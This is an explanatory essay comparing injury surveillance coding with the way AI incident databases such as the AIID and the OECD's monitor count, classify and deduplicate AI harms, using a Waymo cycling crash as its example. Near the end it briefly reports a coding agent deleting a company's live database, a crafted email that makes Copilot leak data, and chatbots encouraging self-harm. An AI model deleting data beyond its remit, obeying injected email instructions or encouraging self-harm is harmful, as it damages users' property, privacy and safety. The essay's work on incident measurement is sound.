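# What injury surveillance coding teaches about building AI incident taxonomies

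## How injuries and AI incidents become statistics

Injury surveillance is the continuous collection, coding and analysis of injury records to guide prevention. Health and road agencies have done this for decades. The work requires a taxonomy, which is a defined set of categories with rules for assigning records to them. Since about 2020, a few much smaller groups have been building similar records of AI incidents, which are events that implicate an AI system in harm. Databases differ on whether near harm counts. Injuries and AI incidents both go through a good deal of processing before they become numbers in a table.

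One crash was recorded both as an injury and as an AI incident. On 16 February 2025, Jenifer Hanki was cycling in a marked bike lane on 7th Street in San Francisco. According to her lawyers, Bay Area Bicycle Law, a passenger in a stopped Waymo driverless taxi opened the rear door into her path. She hit the door and landed in the next traffic lane, where another Waymo struck her.

### From the street to a published table

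An officer who attends a crash like this records on the state's crash report form where and when it happened, which vehicles were involved, what each party did, and how badly each person seems hurt, on a five-step scale from no apparent injury to death. The officer judges severity at the roadside, often before a doctor has seen the injured person. States send their records of fatal crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, which compiles them in the Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS), a census of deaths on US public roads. National figures for nonfatal crashes come from a sample of police reports. Neither source includes crashes that the police never learn about.

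Robotaxi crashes can leave an additional official record, because federal rules have required operators to report certain crashes since 2021. One such report to NHTSA appears to describe Hanki's crash, though the day and street are redacted. An update raised the highest alleged injury severity from "minor" to "moderate". The report also differs from the lawyers' account on a point that matters for blame. In the report, the other Waymo was parked on the opposite side of the bike lane from the stopped one, while the lawyers say it was merging toward the curb.

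Injury researchers reuse hospital data that were collected for other purposes. Clinicians write notes to treat the patient, and a coder later turns the notes into codes, mostly for billing. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has estimated that 50 million people a year in the United States have injuries that need medical attention, and it describes the data that hospitals and emergency departments collect on these injuries as administrative.

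The codes come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the World Health Organization's standard coding system, which grew out of a list of causes of death that the French statistician Jacques Bertillon presented in 1893. An injury gets two kinds of code. One describes the damage to the body, such as a brain injury. The other, the external cause code, describes how the injury came about and is the one that matters for prevention. The National Safety Council's *Technical Appendix Introduction* traces much of today's list of external causes to the sixth revision, in 1948, which expanded the list substantially and added a way to classify where an injury occurred. US death records have used the tenth revision, ICD-10, since 1999, and US hospitals use a more detailed American version of it.

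Hanki's external cause code would most likely be V13.4, which covers the rider of a pedal cycle hurt in a traffic collision with a car, pick-up truck or van. Statisticians then group codes into table rows. In the Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *Groups of underlying causes of injury deaths*, codes V12 to V14 and part of V19 make up the row for cyclists in motor vehicle traffic crashes. The columns divide the deaths by intent: unintentional, suicide, homicide, undetermined, and legal intervention or war. Hanki survived, so her case belongs in a table of hospital visits, which agencies commonly lay out in much the same way.

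Code V13.4 does not record the door, the bike lane or the absence of a driver. But a coder can assign it correctly without settling the dispute over whether the other Waymo was parked or moving. The Wisconsin grouping treats every cyclist crash of this type as unintentional, whereas *Complaint for Monetary and Punitive Damages* (Hanki, 2025) lists intentional battery first among four legal claims, ahead of negligence and product liability.

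### The same crash as an AI incident

Someone searching the hospital data for cases of AI harm would not find this crash. It entered the AI record through the courts and the press. Hanki filed her complaint on 6 June 2025, the *San Francisco Chronicle* reported it, and the technology site Futurism picked up the *Chronicle*'s story.

The crash is now *Incident 1537* in the AI Incident Database. The record's summary attributes the claims to Hanki and mentions alleged failures in Waymo's Safe Exit system, which is supposed to warn passengers before they open a door. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists it among 148 records added to the database from May through July 2026, at least fourteen months after the crash. The record carries the date of the crash, so a chart of incidents by date now shows one more incident for February 2025 than it would have at the end of 2025.

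Daniel Atherton, the database's lead editor, put the crash in a group called "physical-world autonomy, robotics, and safety". The group has 17 other incidents, including a humanoid robot that reportedly kicked a boy at a demonstration and an unmanned US Navy vessel that reportedly capsized a support boat. The injury table groups Hanki with other cyclists hit by cars, regardless of who or what was driving, while the AI database groups her crash with other incidents involving machines that move, even when the machines did very different things. Neither grouping is wrong, but a city engineer would want the first and a robotics regulator the second.

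### The main AI collections

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is the work of a small nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative (2022), which says the database launched publicly in November 2020 and was inspired by aviation databases. The AIID's *About* page also compares it to FARS. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), the editors also had a model closer to software, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme, which gives each publicly known security flaw a single reference number.

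Members of the public submit documents, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database, and editors decide how to classify them. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, distinguish the report, which is a source document, from the incident ID, which is the editors' own short account of an event. Ten articles about one crash should produce ten reports and one incident. The editors record allegations without deciding whether they are true, but they do consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system.

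Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) in May 2026, built from 5,866 submissions. The database's leaderboard credits Atherton with 3,336 report contributions, more than half of that total. The database's contents therefore depend heavily on how he spends his time, which he openly acknowledges. In the summer 2026 batch, a cluster of records from Kosovo came from his decision to work backwards through local election coverage, and he warns against reading such clusters as frequencies. The early records similarly came from a research assistant who took keywords from two existing lists of links, ran Google searches, and opened the promising results on the first three pages. The AIID accordingly describes its records as representative of "public incidents", not of everything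 that has gone wrong.

The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), where software does nearly all the sorting. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the steps since November 2024 are these:

1. A commercial service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and clusters those about the same happening. AIM takes the clusters with AI-related tags.
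2. A small language model discards clusters that look irrelevant. A larger one labels the rest as incidents, as hazards (events in which an AI system could plausibly lead to an incident but has not yet done so) or as unrelated.
3. The models then label the individual articles, and the most common label among them can overrule the label on the cluster.
4. Another model writes the title, summary, type of harm, severity and country from three articles, and checks whether the event matches one already in AIM.

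Articles join an event for up to four days. Later ones are likely to become a separate event, so a story like Hanki's, which arrives with a lawsuit and may return with a verdict, may be counted as two events. Mengesha and colleagues found 14,530 incidents and hazards in AIM in May 2026. By mid-November the OECD site showed about 19,051, though it also reported that incidents had fallen as a share of all AI news. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* also uses shares. It sorts AIM's reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. This keeps overall growth in AI news from looking like growth in harm, but a theme's share can also fall just because coverage of another theme increased.

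AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is an independent repository that Charlie Pownall founded in 2019. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that it takes submissions from the public. Its definition covers events that only potentially cause harm.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses reports from the AIID and collects none of its own. Researchers at MIT use a language model to classify each reported incident and score its severity across ten kinds of harm. They report that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but they still advise treating any trend as only indicative. Any incident missing from the AIID is also missing from the Tracker, so a pattern that appears in both comes from only one source.

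### Why injury data are a useful comparison

In both fields, few of the people who make the records are thinking about statistics. Police officers need to clear the road, clinicians need to treat the patient, and reporters need to meet a deadline. The events are also rare for any one observer and vary a lot. An emergency nurse may see one dooring (a cyclist colliding with an opened car door) a month among hundreds of falls and burns. This makes it hard to categorize events consistently. Injury agencies have dealt with this problem long enough to measure the resulting errors, by having experts re-read charts or by matching police files to hospital files, but AI databases have done little of this so far.

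The comparison is weaker on coverage. A person who dies in a crash gets a death certificate even if the crash attracts no attention, but an AI harm enters the AIID or AIM only if somebody notices it, blames an AI system and publishes an account. Road agencies also have decent estimates of miles driven, while outsiders don't know how much most AI systems are used. Injury coding is therefore more useful to AI incident taxonomies for its methods than for ready-made correction factors.

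### What a count is made of

Mengesha and colleagues observe that a raw incident count mixes at least three things: how much people use AI systems, how often a given amount of use does harm, and how likely a harm is to be noticed and reported. Written as an identity:

$$\text{recorded count} = \text{exposure} \times \text{harm per unit of exposure} \times \text{reporting probability}$$

Exposure is the opportunity for harm, measured in units such as miles driven or conversations held. Reporting probability is the chance that an event enters the database if it meets the case definition, the written test for whether an event counts. Coding error then changes the count for any single category.

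Suppose a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 2, if use grows | Year 2, if attention grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harms per 100,000 conversations | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Actual harms | 200 | 400 | 100 |
| Reporting probability | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| Recorded incidents | 10 | 20 | 20 |

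In both versions of year 2, the recorded count doubles and the chatbot becomes half as dangerous per conversation. But the number of people harmed doubles if use grew and halves if attention grew. Sorting the 20 records more carefully can't distinguish the two cases, because the records don't include how many conversations took place or how much attention journalists paid.

Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 robotaxi incidents in NHTSA's crash reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, nearly twice as many. They estimate that autonomous vehicles drove about 57 million miles in the United States in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles. Reporting these crashes is compulsory, so reporting probability is less of a concern than with news. The mileage is less certain, because the 2025 figure is based on milestones that Waymo announced and a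 guess at its share of the industry.

The identity is a simplification. It gives an expected count, and a count that averages 10 will quite often be 7 or 13 by chance. It also assumes one record per event, an assumption that AIM's four-day rule can violate. Finally, its terms move together, since a product that suddenly gains millions of users also attracts reporters.

### Measuring coding error

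Three statistics describe how well coders categorize records. In a hypothetical example, a coder marks each of 200 incident records as "physical injury" or not, and an expert with more time and better documents then does the same.

| | Expert: injury | Expert: not injury | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder: injury | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Coder: not injury | 10 | 140 | 150 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

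Sensitivity is the share of true cases of a category that the coder put there. Taking the expert as the truth, that is 30 of 40, or 75%. Positive predictive value is the share of records in the category that truly belong there: 30 of 50, or 60%. Together they give the effect on the count:

$$\text{coded count} = \text{true count} \times \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{\text{positive predictive value}} = 40 \times \frac{0.75}{0.60} = 50$$

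The coder has overstated injuries by a quarter. If the coder had wrongly added 10 records instead of 20, both measures would be 75% and the count would be correct at 40, but a quarter of the records counted would be wrong. A correct total is therefore poor evidence of correct coding, and anyone who later studies the individual records will be working with those errors.

Often there is no expert to stand in for the truth, only two coders who may disagree. Cohen's kappa measures their agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect agreement. Treat the two people in the table as equals. They agree on 170 records of 200, or 85%. Chance alone would give them some of that: one says "injury" 25% of the time and the other 20%, so they would both say it for 5% of records and both say "not injury" for 60%, which makes 65% in all. Kappa is the agreement they achieved above chance, divided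 by the most they could have achieved:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.65}{1 - 0.65} \approx 0.57$$

Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare categories. A coder who never marked a record as an injury would still agree with the expert on 160 of the 200 records, or 80%, but would have a kappa of zero.

A kappa near 0.57 is plausible for AI incidents. When Mengesha and colleagues had three people judge whether sampled records described an autonomous vehicle causing injury or property damage, the average kappa between pairs of raters was 0.56. The average between a language model and the human raters was 0.69, but three raters are far too few to conclude that the model is the better coder.

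## Deciding what counts as one incident

Before anyone codes an event, the case definition determines whether it gets a record. The definition specifies which harms qualify, how severe they must be, and what unit the database counts. In an early AIID record, a robot in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the record alongside two of the news reports behind it. One headline gives 54 workers treated, the other gives 24 sent to hospital, and both reports mention one worker in critical condition. Depending on the definition, a database could count this as one incident, two reports, or 1, 24 or 54 casualties.

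### Crashes, casualties and return visits

Road agencies face this choice whenever a crash hurts more than one person. Hanki's collision in San Francisco was one crash with one casualty and two Waymos, but a bus crash might have thirty casualties. An engineer looking for dangerous junctions wants to count crashes, while a hospital planning its beds wants to count casualties. The federal FARS database allows both counts because it has linked tables for crashes, vehicles and people.

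People can also have more than one injury. *The CBS test*, which draws on a household survey of 8,065 people in Cameroon, reports that 471 of them had a total of 503 injuries in the past year. Counting injuries would give a rate about 7% higher than counting injured people.

Hospital data can also count one injury more than once when a patient is readmitted. University of Otago's *Understanding NIQS Injury Data* describes New Zealand's rule, under which only the first admission for an event counts and a later admission with the same date of injury is a readmission. A patient who returns for more surgery six months later is therefore not counted again.

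AIM's four-day window makes its count depend much more on when articles appear. The OECD has a language model compare each new event with the ten most similar summaries to find existing matches, but this only partly makes up for the problem. Matching on the date and place of the harm would be closer to hospital practice, though news articles don't always give them.

AIID editors already work more like the hospitals. Atherton and McGregor tell them to attach a later lawsuit, recall or apology to the existing incident, which the editors do by hand. Russo and colleagues worked with 815 incidents built from 3,805 reports, so a count of reports would have been almost five times as high.

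### Scales of severity

American police record injury severity on crash report forms using the KABCO scale, named after its codes: K for a death, A for a suspected serious injury, B for a suspected minor injury, C for a possible injury and O for no apparent injury. A bleeding scalp can look worse at the roadside than a ruptured spleen.

Clinical scoring starts from a diagnosis. The Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), as *A review of injury epidemiology in the UK and Europe* describes it, lists over 1,200 injuries and scores each from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximum). For a patient with several injuries, researchers either take the highest score or calculate an Injury Severity Score (ISS), by squaring the highest scores in three body areas and adding them. A head injury scored 4, a chest injury scored 3 and a leg injury scored 2 give

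$$\text{ISS} = 4^2 + 3^2 + 2^2 = 29$$

Police and clinical definitions of "serious" don't match well. The New Zealand Automobile Association used hospital admissions and Auckland's trauma registry to separate more serious from less serious cases among crashes that police data would mostly label "serious". Its *Serious Injuries Final Report September 2017* (2017) also cautions that an injury can pose little threat to life and still cause long-term disability.

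Madsen and Lund (2022), in *Severity in a Norwegian hospitalized injury material*, applied two severity measures to the same 177,663 hospital patients aged 25 to 64. The high-severity group contained 4,186 patients (2.4%) when measured by threat to life and 36,573 (20.6%) when measured by probability of long-term disability. The second measure therefore counts nearly nine times as many people as seriously injured, and the difference comes from the definition of severity rather than from coding errors.

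### Counting injuries that any hospital would record

Colin Cryer and John Langley, injury researchers in New Zealand, gave a different reason for a severity threshold, which is that an admission reflects the hospital's decision as well as the patient's injury. AIHW, Australia's national health statistics agency, warns that trends in hospital cases can mislead because admission policies vary over time and between places. If a hospital starts sending people with broken wrists home the same day, admissions fall even though just as many people are breaking their wrists, because the reporting probability in the count identity has changed.

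Cryer and Langley propose counting only injuries so severe that practically any hospital would admit the patient. The probability that such an injury is reported then stays near 1, so changes in the count mostly reflect changes in the number of these injuries. In *Injury Indicators Update*, Cryer (2004) gives this as the advantage of a high threshold, which minimises the effects of how people use health services.

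New Zealand adopted the idea in its official statistics. Scoop's *Serious Injury Outcome Indicators*, which carries the government release, defines a serious non-fatal injury as one where a patient admitted to hospital has a probability of death of at least 6.9%. The provisional rate for 2020 was 226.8 per 100,000 people. The usual way to get such a probability from ICD codes is to take, for each diagnosis, the share of past patients who survived, and multiply the shares together. Suppose a patient has two injuries with survival shares of 0.96 and 0.95. Neither injury would reach the threshold alone, but together they do:

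$$1 - (0.96 \times 0.95) = 0.088, \text{ or } 8.8\%$$

Researchers can check whether hospitals admit nearly everyone with a given injury. In *Towards valid 'serious non-fatal injury' indicators for international comparisons*, Cryer, Miller and colleagues used emergency department records from regions of Canada, Denmark, Greece, Spain and the United States to calculate the share of patients admitted for each diagnosis. Fractures of the femur had a high probability of admission in every region. The evidence was also strong for bleeding inside the skull and for injuries to the liver and spleen, and a little weaker for closed fractures of the lower leg. For all diagnoses above New Zealand's threshold combined, the probability was 0.82 in the Canadian region, 0.89 in the Danish one and 0.90 in the Greek one. These probabilities are high, but local practice could still have some effect on the count.

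McClure and colleagues criticized the approach, finding that neither long bone fractures nor length of stay was a sensitive or specific indicator of serious injury, which they defined as an ISS of 16 or more. *Measure for measure* (Cryer, Langley and colleagues, 2002) responds to them. Some of this disagreement is about what an indicator is for. A broken femur with no other injury typically scores 3 on the AIS, which gives an ISS of 9. That is below the critics' threshold, but hospitals record such injuries reliably.

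More seriously, the argument assumes that hospitals admit the people who need care. Cryer and colleagues restrict their list to countries with well-developed health care. In the Cameroonian survey, only half of the injuries with a sign of severity led to a hospital stay, even among people who had reached formal care. The threshold also excludes many hand injuries that permanently disable people but don't lead to a hospital stay. And one severe outcome isn't a reliable proxy for another. Cryer expected New Zealand's fatal and serious non-fatal injury rates to move together from 1994, but the fatal rate fell and the serious non-fatal rate rose.

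Few AI harms are identified and recorded as reliably as a broken femur. A death in a collision with a robotaxi comes close, because police attend, the operator has to report it and journalists are interested. A suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot is just as severe, and a death certificate will record it, but it reaches an AI database only if somebody reads the conversations and makes the connection public. A high severity threshold would therefore make the count more consistent mainly where the AI system's role is obvious. It would also exclude harm that builds slowly and is spread across many people. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes, where no one person has the resources to bring a claim.

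### What the AIID and the OECD count as harm

The AIID defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system. The OECD puts actual and potential harm in separate categories. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an incident as an event that leads directly or indirectly to one of four kinds of harm: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal protections, and harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that has not led to such harm but plausibly could is a hazard.

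The two schemes classify potential harm differently. The AIID counts a near harm as an incident when the system set off a chain of events that could easily have caused harm and something independent of the system prevented the harm. It records other potential harms separately, as "issues". Perset and Aranda include near misses under hazards, along with AI risks more generally. The AIID column below follows examples in Atherton and McGregor; the OECD column applies the OECD's definitions to the same events.

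| Event | AIID | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| An automated car hits someone | Incident | Incident |
| A worker cuts the power to a dangerous robot just in time | Incident (near harm) | Hazard |
| A robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down | Usually not a near harm | Arguably a hazard |
| Researchers show that a type of model is open to attack | Issue | Hazard, if harm is plausible |

The word "alleged" makes less difference than it might seem to, because AIM's software uses only news articles and so works from allegations too, even though the OECD's definition says that the AI system leads to the harm. The definitions differ more over how developers build AI systems. Perset and Aranda say that training a model on proprietary information could itself cause harm by infringing copyright, whereas Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to count an event merely because someone collected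 data for AI training. AIAAIC, as Sidhu and colleagues quote it, defines an incident as a sudden event that "becomes public", so a harm that nobody publicises doesn't count.

Neither the AIID nor the OECD sets a high bar for severity. A corrected court filing or an unjustified account suspension can qualify for the AIID, but thousands of complaints about a chatbot being offline don't unless the outage had serious consequences for someone. The OECD defines serious incidents and disasters as subsets, but it leaves each jurisdiction to decide what is serious, and lawmakers have set different thresholds. The OECD also lets a "series of events" be a single incident, partly so that an accumulation of small incidents can amount to a serious one. That is sensible for a regulator, but it leaves a statistician with no rule for where one incident stops. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem,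 along with whether a recurring failure counts once or many times.

### Why AIM is ten times the size of the AIID

In May 2026, AIM held 14,530 records, of which 9,218 were incidents and 5,312 were hazards. The AIID held 1,460 incidents, so AIM was about ten times as large with hazards included and 6.3 times as large without them. Hazards equal 41% of the 13,070-record difference between the two. The incident–hazard split can explain at most that share, because some of AIM's hazards are near misses that the AIID would count as incidents.

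The other 7,758 records must come mostly from differences in method. Some reflect wider coverage, because AIM's software reads far more news than the AIID's volunteers do, and others come from counting the same event repeatedly. Mengesha and colleagues found two causes of inflated counts in AIM. The four-day window is too short, since coverage of an incident often continues for months or years. AIM also counts composite stories, articles about a pattern or a general danger rather than one event.

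For US cases involving chatbots and self-harm, they report that AIM returned 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed composite stories and duplicates, three individual cases remained, or about one for every 26 entries. Across the whole monitor, an average of 6.3 entries per event would be enough to bring AIM's incident count down to the AIID's total. The self-harm ratio can't be typical, though, because at that ratio AIM's 9,218 incidents would represent only about 360 events, which isn't believable for a system that scans so much more news than the AIID. Chatbot suicides attract lawsuits and steady commentary, so they probably produce unusually many duplicates. Checking a few hundred randomly chosen AIM entries by hand would give a much better estimate.

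The AIID has the opposite problem, because some of its entries cover many events. Paeth and colleagues cite one about a federal investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal crashes. Another covers the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The editors could have treated the harm to each family as a separate incident.

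Current AIID rules can also lead to double counting. Atherton and McGregor's October 2026 guide allows a disinformation campaign and a notable event within it to have separate records, provided that editors link the two. Anyone who adds up entries without following the links will count that event twice. The guide also treats aggregate studies as issues if they don't identify individual cases. In 2024, however, Paeth and colleagues described indexing society-wide harms as incidents, so some older entries may not qualify under the present rules.

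### Twelve entries on chatbots and self-harm

The choice of unit can change a trend as well as a total. Mengesha and colleagues had a language model search the AIID for cases where a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in US users. The model found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. It also estimated how many instances of harm each entry covered, which gave a harm count of 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025.

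Six of the twelve entries for 2025 describe individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Three describe safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful replies. The remaining three are composites: a warning from the American Psychological Association, a statement from OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and an assessment of harmful chatbot characters on several platforms. The OpenAI statement and the assessment of characters account for nearly all the harm count.

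| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| AIID individual cases | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
| AIID assessed harm count | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | about 5,000–55,000 times |
| AIM entries | 8 | 77 | about 10 times |
| AIM individual cases | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| AIM harm count for those cases | 1 | 4 | 4 times |

The number of individual cases tripled in both databases, but with numbers this small the agreement could easily be luck. The databases differ on almost everything else here. For 2025, AIM had more than six times as many entries as the AIID but only half as many distinct cases.

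None of the rows is a reliable count of victims. The six cases in the AIID suggest about six people, if each involved one person, and the safety tests presumably harmed nobody. The large harm count isn't a number of people either, because the language model was asked about conversations, and one user can have many. Using the OpenAI statement is also a problem, because the number of users who show signs of suicidal thinking measures how often a chatbot had the opportunity to do harm, not how often it did. A large harm count isn't necessarily too high, since Mengesha and colleagues estimate from usage data that about 4 million such conversations took place in 2025. The problem is that two entries almost entirely determine the total.

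An AI database could borrow the road agencies' solution and store these units separately. Each event would have one row, with a field for the number of people harmed (as a range, if necessary) and a link to any wider campaign. Composite stories would go in a different table. An analyst could then count events or victims without guessing what each entry represents.

### Recording near misses

Recording near misses can reveal a fault before anyone gets hurt. An early AIID record concerns Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. Whether such a car hits someone depends largely on who is crossing, but the fault in the car is the same either way. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries formally monitor near misses to detect problems, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

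The main argument against counting near misses together with harms is that a near miss, unlike a death, is recorded only if someone notices it and chooses to write it down. A company that logs every close call will look more dangerous than one that logs none, which penalises the behaviour that safety engineers want to encourage. The boundary is also hard to apply. If a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer who has cloned a relative's voice, Atherton and McGregor count a near harm. If a robot's own safety system prevents an injury, they usually don't. To tell these cases apart, editors need details that news reports often leave out.

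An incident database can include both harmful events and near misses if a separate flag marks which is which. Engineers can then study the near misses, and statisticians can leave them out. But coders need enough information to set the flag. In an early classification of 100 incidents in the AI Incident Database, coders marked 41 as having caused harm, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear. Even if they coded all the clear cases correctly, the number of near misses could have been anywhere from 15 to 59.

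Coders using a later taxonomy in the AI Incident Database, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, assess whether tangible harm occurred, was imminent or was not imminent. They record whether an AI system was involved in a separate field and don't consider it when assessing harm, so they can record that an injury occurred even if they are unsure about the technology.

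AIM's split between incidents and hazards partly works as a flag, since users can filter for either, but it doesn't separate a car that nearly hit someone from an article warning that cars might. The label also depends on press coverage, because the articles' labels can override the original one. A flag that serves both groups of users needs at least four values: harm, near miss, potential harm only, and unclear. An analyst could then remove near misses from the AIID's incidents, or find them among AIM's hazards, and compare the two databases using the same definition.

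## Choosing the dimensions and categories to code

A harm flag is one axis, meaning one question that coders answer about each record. Taxonomies usually have several axes, and their designers can give each one its own field or combine several answers into a single code. ICD-10 mostly combines them. For example, Hanki's code, V13.4, covers her role as a cyclist, the type of vehicle that hit her, the traffic setting and the lack of intent.

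### One code or several fields

A fused code is quick to use, because the coder makes one choice and the analyst handles one column. But the number of possible codes multiplies with every axis. Suppose a scheme has 5 intents, 20 mechanisms, 15 places and 10 activities. Separate fields would need 50 values in total, while fused codes would need

$$5 \times 20 \times 15 \times 10 = 15{,}000$$

ICD-10 avoids this because its designers left out most combinations and gave the most detail to common events. It has 20 categories for unintentional falls, with separate ones for stairs, ladders and beds, but a single category for suicide by jumping from a high place. Anyone who wants to find every fatal fall, whatever the intent, has to collect codes from different parts of the list.

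The external cause matrix is a lookup table that assigns each code to a mechanism and an intent, so analysts don't have to do this themselves. The National Center for Health Statistics (2025), part of the CDC, publishes spreadsheets that do this for the codes US hospitals use. For ordinary ICD-10, four rows of the matrix look like this, without the column for legal intervention and war:

| | Unintentional | Suicide | Homicide | Undetermined |
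|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | W00–W19 | X80 | Y01 | Y30 |
| Drowning | W65–W74 | X71 | X92 | Y21 |
| Firearm | W32–W34 | X72–X74 | X93–X95 | Y22–Y24 |
| Machinery | W24, W30–W31 | none | none | none |

An analyst can add along a row to count deaths by mechanism, or down a column to count them by intent. But the matrix can only recover facts that the codes contain. ICD-10 has no code for suicide using machinery, so a coder would have to put such a death in a residual category, and no lookup table could then show that machinery was involved.

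The International Classification of External Causes of Injury (ICECI), which the WHO introduced in experimental form in 1998, has used separate fields for different aspects of an injury from the start. Its seven core axes are intent, mechanism, objects or substances, place, activity, alcohol use, and use of other psychoactive drugs. Five optional modules add detail on violence, transport, places, sports and occupation.

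Ahmadian, Salehi and Padidar (2021), in *International classification of external causes of injury*, tested ICECI at a large trauma centre in Kerman, Iran. A researcher interviewed 322 randomly chosen patients or their relatives, and two coders applied ICECI to the answers. They could classify the data for 92% of patients. The abstract also gives 70%, but the detailed results support 92%. Of the 25 failures, 18 concerned what the patient was doing when injured.

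Coding all the axes took three minutes per patient on average. Interviews took up to ten minutes each and were necessary because at most one of the 322 hospital records covered all seven axes. For all 2,004 injured patients from whom the sample was drawn, coding would have taken about 100 hours and interviewing up to 334. Most of the time needed for extra axes is therefore spent finding out the facts.

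Even after the interviews, the object that caused the injury remained unknown for 34 patients, and 85 were coded under "other activities", such as walking or sitting. Separate fields limit the information lost, because a coder who doesn't know the activity can still record the mechanism. But cross-tabulating many axes can leave many cells empty. In the invented scheme above, 322 patients could fill at most about 2% of the 15,000 combinations.

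ICD-11 is a compromise in that its stem codes for external causes still fuse intent with mechanism, but extension codes can add the place, object or activity. *Postcoordination of codes in ICD-11* explains that a coder starts with a stem code, which can stand alone, and may attach extension codes, which can't. The extension codes keep the main list short, but *ICD-11 extension codes support detailed clinical abstraction and comprehensive classification* acknowledges that they make code strings longer and aren't mutually exclusive. Analysts also have to learn to use the results, and *Enhancing Australian Mortality Data to Meet Future Health Information Demands* notes that methods for handling groups of linked codes need more work.

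Optional codes also make blanks ambiguous. A record with no extension code for alcohol could mean that nobody had been drinking or that the coder skipped the code. *Structuring medico-legal autopsy data for public health surveillance*, which applied ICD-11 external cause codes to 423 non-natural deaths, distinguishes "no evidence" of alcohol from "unknown", "not documented" and "not applicable". An AI incident database could do the same with almost no extra work.

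### What the AI taxonomies record

Contributors have applied three taxonomies to the records of the AI Incident Database (AIID), according to its *List of taxonomies*. They come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), researchers linked to the AIID, and the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks. Sidhu and colleagues divide such taxonomies into those that classify what harm an incident caused and those that classify why it happened.

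The CSET taxonomy is mainly about harm. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) separates tangible harm, which a third party can observe and verify, from intangible harm such as discrimination. One incident can involve both, as in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, where families fell into debt (tangible) and the model treated a second nationality as a sign of risk (intangible). Other fields cover the sector, the number of people injured and how closely a human supervised the system. CSET's coders don't separate actual from potential intangible harm, because the reports seldom contain enough detail.

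The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy covers the technical causes of incidents. Pittaras and McGregor's *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* uses three linked lists: what the system was for, how its developers built it, and why it failed. In one example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The goal is translation, the methods include a neural network, and the failure causes include limited training data. News reports rarely explain a system's internals, so coders look at how experts explained similar incidents and mark each label as "known" or "potential". In the first 41 incidents, 51% of labels were marked "potential".

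Coding an incident with the GMF takes three to five minutes when the labels it needs already exist, about as long as with ICECI, and 20 to 30 minutes when the coder has to create new ones. At the faster rate, coding the 1,460 incidents in the AIID as of May 2026 would take roughly 73 to 122 hours. That isn't much for a funded organisation, though the first coders were researchers and engineers with PhD-level expertise, whose time is expensive.

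The MIT researchers have a causal taxonomy and a domain taxonomy. The causal taxonomy has three fields: whether a human or an AI system was the main cause, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy, in the version that the AI Incident Database (AIID) uses, sorts incidents into seven broad domains and 23 narrower ones. The AIID's *MIT* page shows labels for 988 incidents, and 958 of them (97%) are "post-deployment". The timing field makes sense for a catalogue of risks, many of which arise during development, but it does little to distinguish incidents from one another, because they mostly become public after people start using a system.

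*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) classifies the mechanisms by which AI agents fail. Agents are AI systems that can take actions, such as running commands or sending emails. The registry's 487 records, from 2022 to 2026, have separate fields for the AI system's role, how the event became public, the mechanism, and whether anyone suffered real harm. Coders recorded realised harm when a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database, and a demonstration when researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data.

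The registry's coders had the same problem as the Kerman hospital but could not interview the patient. For 390 of the 487 records, public sources didn't describe how any safeguards performed, and the coders could not establish the agent's level of access to tools for any record. An axis is worth adding only if coders can fill it in from the sources for a fair share of records.

### Lists that mix causes with harms

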